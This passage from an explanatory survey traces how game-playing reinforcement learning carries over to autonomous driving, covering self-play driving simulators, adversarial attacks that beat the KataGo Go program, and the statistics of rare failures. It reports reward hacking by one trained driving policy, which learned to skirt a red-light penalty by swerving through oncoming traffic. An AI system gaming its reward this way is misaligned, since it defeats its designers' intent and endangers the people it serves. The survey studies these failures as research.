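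| MonoRace | Real track | Estimated position and the next gates | Varied physics, recalibration, separate perception program |
| Drones of Geles and colleagues | Real track | Positions from motion capture | Varied opponents and a model of the air other drones push down |

No system in the table maps camera images directly to motor commands on a real machine. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes an attempt to build one and notes that the champion-level drones were still modular. On small model cars, engineers often add conventional software to help the learner. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with a fixed controller, lets a network correct it, and phases the controller out until the network drives alone. The method is designed to work on a real car without further training. *Race to Recovery* (2026) starts with a racing policy that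 discovered drifting by itself and uses it to develop a controller that recovers from skids.

Modular software has done well in full-size cars. Eight teams raced 550-horsepower driverless cars in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, and a team from Munich won the four-car final. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the Munich team's separate programs for sensing, planning and control. A simulator would struggle here partly because tyre grip commonly varies by 50% around a race track, and the team stored a map of this variation.

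Reinforcement learning has also succeeded in table tennis with Ace, a robot arm announced by Sony AI (2026). Ace reacts in 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players (Sony AI, *Inside Project Ace*). It beat three of four strong players in December 2025 (SlashGear, *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*). Table tennis has fixed scoring and players with opposed interests, and Ace has nine cameras around the court (Fortune, *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026).

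These results show that game methods can work outside games, with most of the extra work going into perception and the simulator's errors. Racing still has a clear aim and a known course. A crash ends a race without killing anyone, so engineers could test unfinished policies on the real machine.

### Three views of what the games lacked

Researchers disagree about the broader lesson. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people know, and that future agents will learn mostly from their own experience. They say the game systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open problems with many vaguely defined rewards. They propose basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as heart rate and sleep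 for an agent that helps a person get fit. As an example of what experience adds, they cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, argued in the essay *The Second Half* (2025) that game-playing agents instead lacked knowledge of the world, which eventually came from training language models on text. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and prior knowledge, and Yao thinks researchers ranked them in the wrong order. OpenAI built environments and trained agents that mastered Dota 2, but its agents came nowhere near using a computer or browsing the web, and skill in one game did not carry over to another. An agent that Yao once trained on text adventures needed millions of steps to learn one game and then could not play the next, whereas a person who enters a new dungeon already knows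 that it is dangerous and that a weapon would help.

Andrej Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the early focus on games a misstep and doubted that games would lead to general intelligence. He said that an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse came too soon, because agents that press keys at random hardly ever earn a reward, and they first needed the understanding that language models now provide. He also criticised reinforcement learning itself for using one final result to judge every step of a long attempt, including the wrong turns.

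The game results provide some evidence for each side. AlphaZero did better without human games than AlphaGo did with them, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but AlphaStar needed human games. Driving resembles StarCraft more than Go in this respect, because a car has to deal with habits people have already formed.

### Language models that practise

Since 2024, AI companies have combined the two ideas by first training a language model on text and then letting it practise by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and an action is the next piece of text, which may be a command to a computer. The reward comes from a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model mainly for correct final answers, without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest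 rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Prior knowledge helps most with exploration. An agent that picks randomly among 18 joystick actions needs trillions of attempts on average to make ten correct choices in a row, but one that already picks the right action half the time needs about a thousand.

These models now handle long tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model reached about an hour in March 2025. In February 2026 METR estimated more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error.

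Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the role-playing game Pokémon Blue in 2025, but its first complete run took about 800 hours and it had help from software that read the game's memory. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra played through the start of World of Warcraft. Both are general-purpose models, whereas DQN had to learn each Atari game from scratch.

This supports Yao's view that prior knowledge was the missing part, but the new method still relies on two features of games. Software tests give an agreed score, and a computer can restart a coding task as often as training requires. A car pretrained on recordings of human drivers would still lack an agreed score. Large language models are also slow, which is a problem in traffic but not in Pokémon Blue, where the game waits for each move.

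## Driving policies trained by self-play

If the game results carry over to driving, training a car the way OpenAI trained its Dota 2 heroes should produce a good driver. Apple tests this in its self-play simulator, GigaFlow, by using PPO to train one shared policy without recordings of human drivers.

### How GigaFlow trains

The simulator runs 38,400 towns at once on eight graphics processors, with 1 to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight maps, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. In under ten days, the cars drove 1.6 billion km. That took about 9,500 simulated years, a fifth of the practice OpenAI Five had. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than 5 dollars per million km.

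The simulator is fast because it does not render images. Each car instead receives a structured observation of the nearby lanes and road edges, the stop lines and their lights, and the position, size, direction and speed of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations. The policy picks one of 12 actions, each a combination of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. The policy and the value function are separate networks with three million parameters each.

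On a straight, empty road, the value function predicts the coming reward almost exactly, so PPO has almost nothing to learn from. Most driving is similarly predictable, so GigaFlow uses advantage filtering. An action's advantage is the difference between its result and the value function's prediction, and GigaFlow discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of the recent maximum. This removes about 80% of the steps and makes training 2.3 times as fast. In a shorter comparison run without the filter, the policy also stopped improving at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

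The Apple team had to write its own simulator, whereas Dota 2 was already a finished game. Once crashes became rare, simulator errors caused many of those that remained. For example, some cars were counted as leaving the road because of gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes. The team trained many policies, watched videos of the crashes and corrected the errors, and the scores improved each time.

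### A different reward for every driver

GigaFlow's reward has nine terms. A car earns points for reaching waypoints and its goal, keeping to its lane, and moving forward. It loses points for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, crossing a stop line on red, reversing and, very slightly, for taking time.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each car mostly random reward weights at the start of an episode, rather than looking for one correct weight for each term. The penalty for a collision, for example, is a random number between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across traffic, just before a goal worth 1 point. It can take a tight gap now, with a 4% chance of a crash at 36 km/h that ends the trip, or wait 30 seconds for a safe gap. Waiting takes 100 decisions, which reduces the discounted value of the goal to 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905.

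- A car that drew 0 loses 1 point in a crash. Going now is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.92, so it goes.
- A car that drew 3 loses 4 points. Going now is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 4 = 0.80, so it waits.

Each car's observation includes its own reward weights but not those of other cars, so the policy has to handle both patient and reckless drivers without knowing which it faces. During training, up to 5% of cars are occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. GigaFlow gets varied opponents from one network, whereas AlphaStar got them from its league. After training, an engineer can make the network drive cautiously by setting the reward weights.

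### What GigaFlow achieved

The researchers tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks, without adjusting the network for any of them. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Other traffic | Best earlier program | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based cars and staged hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenarios | Rule-based cars that follow their lane | 92.2 | 93.8 |
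| Waymax | Rule-based cars that follow recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real cities that GigaFlow had never trained on. CARLA is a weaker test of new surroundings because GigaFlow's training maps are variants of CARLA's towns. The earlier CARLA program also received exact positions, so the score can't be compared with those of the camera-based networks in the 2020 survey.

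The nuPlan margin is small, and the test is easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) shows that lane following with a collision check is nearly enough to solve it. PDM, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.1. It considers 15 candidate paths, predicts that everyone else will keep their current speed, and takes the one it rates highest.

GigaFlow collided in 15 of the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 of the 44,097 Waymax scenarios. After reviewing every case, the researchers blamed their policy for none of the nuPlan collisions and five of the Waymax ones. In most of the rest, two road users already overlapped when the scenario began, or a rule-based car or pedestrian ran into GigaFlow's car. The researchers were judging their own policy, but it was plainly not at fault in scenarios that began with a collision.

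In the best-known result, cars in the simulator averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, which included collisions and departures from the road. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the simulator test measured how reliably the policy drives among careful copies of itself. All 50 cars in a town ran the same policy, with weights set for maximum caution. The researchers removed the random disturbances and erratic drivers used in training, let the policy act 15 times a second, and made every vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side than it was.

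The rerouting test is better evidence of something like planning. A GigaFlow car took another road because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead, about 16 seconds away at 36 km/h. The precomputed route distances in the car's observation still favoured the blocked road, so the policy had to give more weight to the obstruction, which appears in the observation as a parked vehicle. The value function had already lowered its estimates for the road leading to the obstruction. No part of the program searches ahead, so the network must have learned this during training.

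Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and left out perception almost entirely. They say that nobody can make claims about such policies on real roads until researchers have dealt with the transfer from simulation.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GigaFlow's results in order to drive a real car in Tartu. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. As in GigaFlow, each car had its own reward weights. They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single graphics processor. One adds a memory to GigaFlow's Deep Sets design, which condenses any number of nearby objects into a summary of fixed size. The other is a Transformer, which compares the objects with one another.

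| | GigaFlow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Practice | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

Scale alone doesn't explain the huge gap in CARLA. The Tartu networks had never practised on CARLA's maps, and larger networks did hardly better in early experiments. On Waymax, the Transformer outscored the best program before GigaFlow, though it had less than a hundredth of GigaFlow's practice.

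CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route a car completes by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The Transformer completed 84% of the official routes, but infractions reduced its score to 29. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow did. It lost points largely for breaking traffic rules, and the reward caused many of these violations.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for touching it. In about 84% of the violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which the simulator allows but CARLA counts as an offence. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane, which the network had learned to do. With the reward weights used in the test,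 the penalty is 1 point for crossing a red line but only about 0.25 for a second of driving against the traffic. This is a classic case of reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. GigaFlow rarely ran red lights although its reward was very similar, and Sisask and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

Stop lines had hardly any effect on how the cars behaved. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for crossing these lines and hoped that the cars would learn to give way. They then built 63 scenarios in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The cars had learned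 a shared convention for who goes first, as the Hanabi agents did for their hints, and this convention doesn't depend on the sign. A human on the main road would not expect the car on the side road to pull out.

The policy also behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The only part of the reward that concerned pedestrians was a penalty for hitting one.

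Some of these faults are easy to correct by penalizing cars that drive through a junction on red or pass a waiting pedestrian. But a reward can only enforce a rule that someone has written as a program. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way at a stop line, though a driving examiner can tell at a glance.

The experiment also gives some support to the randomised approach. The researchers varied how strongly each car responded to its steering and accelerator, without giving the policy the settings. Networks trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently. MonoRace's designers varied the properties of their simulated drone for the same reason.

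### Traffic that drives differently

In self-play, a driving policy trains among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting policies trained in PufferDrive among other kinds of traffic. They picked the 1,000 most interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. They then trained policies by self-play for up to 10¹¹ steps, or about 300 years of driving.

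With a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, the policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that ran the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. More training did not steadily reduce that rate. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, increased the difference between the two collision rates.

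The final scores, which also count comfort and lane keeping, show the same pattern. The policy trained with the simple reward scored 59 out of 100 among copies of itself, 45 among the formula-driven cars and 37 among cars that replayed recorded movements. Part of the last drop is unavoidable, because replayed cars don't brake for others.

This is the clearest evidence that scale alone is not enough. It does not refute GigaFlow, which did well among three kinds of rule-based traffic after training with random reward weights and about 30 times as much practice. Distelzweig and colleagues call such random weights a highly effective remedy. But GigaFlow's practice differed in both amount and variety, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The Tartu networks had varied practice but less of it, and Sisask and colleagues still found them too dependent on other drivers' cooperation.

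Distelzweig and colleagues also tried a less demanding remedy, in which PDM drives and the trained network takes over only when all of PDM's candidate paths fail. The program then simulates the network's preferred actions for one second and chooses among them. Among the formula-driven cars, this combination scored 57 on the interactive scenes, compared with 45 for the network alone and 24 for PDM alone. A little search and some hand-written rules therefore improved considerably on what self-play had learned, much as search improves the play of chess networks.

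### Half an hour of human driving

AlphaStar stayed close to human play because its training penalised it for deviating from it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to cars and measures how much human driving data this requires. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

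They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate recorded human drivers, and froze it. Then they trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. PPO minimised

PPO's usual loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. It is the sum, over all actions, of

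anchor's probability × ln(anchor's probability / policy's probability)

Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2 in some situation. If the policy reverses these probabilities, D is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25 = 0.83. If the policy brakes with probability 0.7, D is only 0.03. The policy can still depart from the anchor where the gain in reward is large enough, and it needs to because an anchor trained on so little data drives badly by itself.

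The test used 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users replayed their recorded movements. These road users can hit a car that is not at fault, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

| Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
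| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of driving data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions. A network trained by imitation on the whole dataset, 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The 30 minutes of data hardly changed the share of drives without any incident (last column). The policy hit other road users less often but left the road more often.

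With human data, however, the remaining collisions were much milder. Only 2% of the collisions the policy caused changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely, compared with 23% without human data. Discounting also made the policy trained by pure self-play drive faster. It finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, while the policy trained with human data took 6.4 seconds, closer to the pace of the recorded drivers. The policy trained with human data also kept more distance from other vehicles and cut in less.

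Cornelisse and colleagues also tested policies trained only against replayed human traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Policies can therefore also overfit to real human driving if the replayed drivers never react to them.

Replayed traffic is a poor substitute for people because replayed drivers can't respond to the car with annoyance, confusion or courtesy. The policy still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases in the 200 hardest scenes. The method is nevertheless a good way to handle unwritten driving conventions, because half an hour of recordings is far easier to obtain than a formula for those conventions. It has not yet been shown to teach a car what a stop line means.

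### More varied practice

Applied Intuition, which sells vehicle simulation software, has instead tried to make self-play more varied without using human driving. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) take only road layouts from recordings and fill them with scripted road users and obstacles, including crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and parked lorries. Their policy has about 3.5 million parameters and scored 94.2 on the nuPlan scenarios, compared with 93.8 for GigaFlow and 90.6 for CaRL, another planner trained by reinforcement learning.

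These differences are too small to mean much. The trained network also takes reward weights as input, and the researchers chose weights to suit each benchmark. The strongest reason to discount the differences is that replaying the human driver's recorded drive scores only 82, well below PDM's 92, presumably because the simulated traffic moves differently from the traffic the human drove in. TerraZero's top score on InterPlan, a version of the test with accident sites, roadworks and jaywalkers, is more impressive, since Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM scores only 42 there.

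GigaFlow uses one movement model for all road users, so its pedestrians move like small cars. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics, rewards and parts of the network. Pedestrians get no reward for keeping to a lane, and a car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian is twice its penalty for hitting another car. On Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 and GigaFlow 0.619. A version of SHRED with the same physics and rewards for everyone scored 0.604, so the separate treatment accounts for the advantage. Real recordings score 0.722, so SHRED closed about 12% of the gap between GigaFlow and real traffic.

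### From exact positions to camera images

None of these policies is end-to-end in the strict sense. GigaFlow chooses actions with one learned mapping and no search, but like OpenAI Five it receives exact positions as input, and a hand-written program supplies its route distances.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to end-to-end learning. It introduces Gigapixel, a version of PufferDrive that draws what each car's camera would show in a very simple style, with boxes for vehicles and people, flat strips for lane markings and small spheres for traffic lights. Drawing every frame took too much computation for OpenAI in Dota 2, but Gigapixel does it with little. The main computational load is now the large network that processes the images, which would have to process billions of them if it learned by trial and error. The researchers therefore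 used reinforcement learning only on a smaller network and trained the large one in three stages.

1. A teacher with 2.7 million parameters learns by self-play, in GigaFlow's way, from exact positions. It practises for 25 billion steps.
2. A student network drives all the cars in Gigapixel from the drawn images. In each situation, the teacher drives on from the same point in a parallel copy of the simulator, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's path.
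3. The part of the student that processes images learns to give the same internal numbers for a real photograph as for a drawing of the same scene. The part that plans the path stays frozen.

In the second stage, a student policy learns by imitating a program, the teacher, instead of people. The method is DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell, who made the classic analysis of compounding errors, published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The student does the driving, so its own mistakes take it into bad positions, and the teacher then demonstrates how to recover.

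In a comparison using a small image network, imitating the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to pass a score of 60 out of 100 than self-play reinforcement learning from the same images.

Rowe and colleagues tested the student network in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. It scored 38.5 out of 100, against 35.7 for a network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers. In the most hostile scenarios it scored lower, 21.6 against 32.5, because it tended to yield and get stuck while the other network drove fast enough to escape. Its collisions averaged 2 metres per second, against 5.3 for the other network. But it completed only half of the average route, so neither network is close to driving reliably from images.

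A simpler version of the student scored 18.6 on HUGSIM after plain imitation inside Gigapixel. Training one student car among recorded traffic while the teacher corrected it raised the score to 30.1, and letting the student drive every car during training raised it to 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the student's own mistakes, and much less came from self-play in the second stage.

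The method also gives up part of the appeal of end-to-end driving, which is that a network can use cues no engineer thought to list. A student that copies a teacher can't learn to react to anything missing from the teacher's inputs. The third stage makes this worse, because it trains the network to treat a photograph like a drawing made of boxes. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, and that the teacher sometimes reacts to road users that don't appear in the student's camera images.

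They suggest adding human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did, and describe reinforcement learning directly from Gigapixel's images as an open challenge. Chang and colleagues mention another method, TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network. It also avoids reinforcement learning from camera images.

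## Reliability: what a high win rate does and does not show

GigaFlow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against the public. Neither figure shows how often a car would crash on a real road.

- Average skill is how well a system does against the opponents or situations it usually meets. Win rates and Elo ratings measure this.
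- Worst-case skill is how well it does against the opponent or situation that suits it least.
- The failure rate is how often something unacceptable happens per game, journey or mile, in the conditions where people actually use the system.

A program can have a serious weakness and still almost never fail, as long as nobody finds the weakness and it rarely comes up by chance.

### OpenAI Five against the public

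Five days after OpenAI Five beat OG, Berner and colleagues let the public play against it for four days, because they did not regard that victory as proof that it could handle everything human players might try. They wanted to see whether unusual tactics could beat it reliably. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games, to 29 teams.

The 99.4% win rate includes abandoned games as wins. People gave up in 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, sometimes right after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. This probably understates its win rate slightly, since most people who gave up were losing. Its loss rate was therefore between 0.6% and 1%.

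This is an excellent record for a game. But a car that failed on 1% of its journeys would fail about seven times a year if its owner made two ten-mile journeys a day. US drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and at that rate the owner would have one crash in 72 years.

Comparing a lost game to a failed journey is rough, because a failed journey may only mean that the car stops and needs help. But a win rate also does not count mistakes made in games that were won. A Dota 2 team can lose several heroes and still win, whereas one mistake on the road can kill someone.

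### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go should be a good game for learning worst-case skill, because in a two-player zero-sum game self-play could in theory find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether self-play had given KataGo such a strategy. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

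An attacker was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use the network's weights. The attacker's network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When searching, the attacker used KataGo's network to choose its opponent's moves, whereas AlphaZero would use its own network. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

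When KataGo played without search, the first attacker beat it by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% until just before it lost the ring.

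The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats strong professionals, so no single ranking can describe amateurs, the attacker and KataGo.

People could copy the strategy because it is a general idea, not a memorised sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from records of the attacker's games. The researcher then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

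A July 2026 match against the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, gives a sense of how strong KataGo is in normal play. Shin won by two games to one, but he had a two-stone advantage and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it won 47% of games.

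Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was to train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender faced many versions of the attack. The other was to replace the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with variants of the ring attack.

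| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More again (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of training, an attacker that started afresh won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Any fixed attack was also easy to defend against. But what the defender learned did not carry over to slightly different rings, although people find all of them about equally easy to handle.

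Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness. KataGo sometimes gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, Wu attributes the failure on rings to their rarity in self-play, which gives the network too few examples to learn them well. The rule against repetition also makes no difference in almost all positions, and the network's output does not reflect it even in the few where it decides the game. In an earlier discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that the network had learned a simple way of judging whether a group is safe, which is right more than 99.9% of the time but goes wrong on rings. Wu also suspected that the convolutional design was a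 cause, but the transformer's defeat makes that less likely.

People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before them. A driving system could have a similarly hidden flaw. Almost nobody on the road is trying to make a car crash, so the system doesn't need to withstand an opponent trained for months to beat it. But traffic could trigger the flaw by accident, and every car running the same network would have it.

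### How many miles without a death are enough?

Testers who want to know a car's failure rate can simply drive it and count the failures. If the chance of failure in each mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Had OpenAI Five won all 7,257 of its public games, the bound would have been 3/7,257, or one loss in about 2,400 games. US drivers have a reported crash about once in 53,000 ten-mile journeys, so not even a perfect record over that many journeys would show that a car crashes as rarely as people do.

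Deaths are far rarer. In 2025 the US rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to the road safety agency NHTSA (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 430 million. NHTSA's early estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, and matching that would take about 303 million miles. The safer human drivers become, the longer the test.

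Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, using the 2013 rate of 1.09, and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20%, assuming it is about the same as for human drivers, would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

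Showing that a fleet is as safe as human drivers takes much less driving for crashes and injuries than for deaths, because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury, or about 1.6 million without a crash. Many crashes go unreported, however, so the true human rates are higher. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes. An outside study found that they might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but its results were inconclusive for injuries and deaths.

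The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change during the test. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points this out while agreeing with RAND's conclusion. Strictly, the count starts again after a software update or a move to a city with snowy winters. The Go attacks are an extreme case of changed conditions, since KataGo's users would have learned nothing about its results against the attacker from thousands of wins against ordinary opponents.

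### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are hard to learn from as well as hard to count. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contains almost no information about them.

A network learns by averaging the changes computed from many examples. If only one example in a million involves danger, and the changes from the rest vary at random but cancel out on average, the random variation hides the contribution of the few useful examples. Liu and Feng prove that if a share 10^−r of the examples matters, averaging over all of them gives an estimate with at least 10^r times the variance of one that sets the changes from ordinary examples to zero. For one in a million (r = 6), plain averaging therefore needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. The proof assumes that the random changes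 are about as large in ordinary examples as in dangerous ones, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true at the start of training.

Learning also gets harder as the car improves, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In a million miles, a car that has one every 1,000 miles will have 1,000 of them, while a car that has one every 100,000 miles will have ten.

Games mostly don't have this problem. In self-play, one side loses every game of Go, so failures are as common as successes however strong the program becomes. In a 2022 draft under the same title, Liu and Feng distinguish the curse of rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the data a task needs grows explosively with its number of variables. They credit deep reinforcement learning with overcoming the curse of dimensionality in games, but argue that rarity is a completely different problem. This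 is a strong objection to premise 4 of the 2020 argument, because the vast number of states in Go is a problem of dimensionality, so success there is little evidence that a network can learn from events it hardly ever sees.

The same imbalance affects a program that tries to recognise danger. Suppose one moment in a million is dangerous, and a warning system catches 99% of dangerous moments and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the others. In a million moments it would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. Braking for every alarm would make a car unusable, but ignoring them all would sometimes lead to a crash. Bai, Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in existing methods, which are either too cautious or miss dangerous events (*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, 2024). They address it by training in stages, with dangerous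 examples making up a larger share of the data each time.

### Making rare events common

Engineers can partly make up for the rarity of dangerous situations by staging them in a simulator, as Sony staged slingshot passes for GT Sophy and Apple added bad drivers to GigaFlow. GigaFlow's advantage filter also reduces the imbalance by discarding uneventful steps.

KataGo is the best test of training on known weaknesses, and the result is mixed. Wu saw a dramatic improvement in the network's judgement of many ring positions within two months of adding them to self-play. But someone had to discover the weakness first, and the network then learned the kinds of ring it had practised better than rings in general. In the nine-round experiment, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, faster ways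 of finding attacks and training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league.

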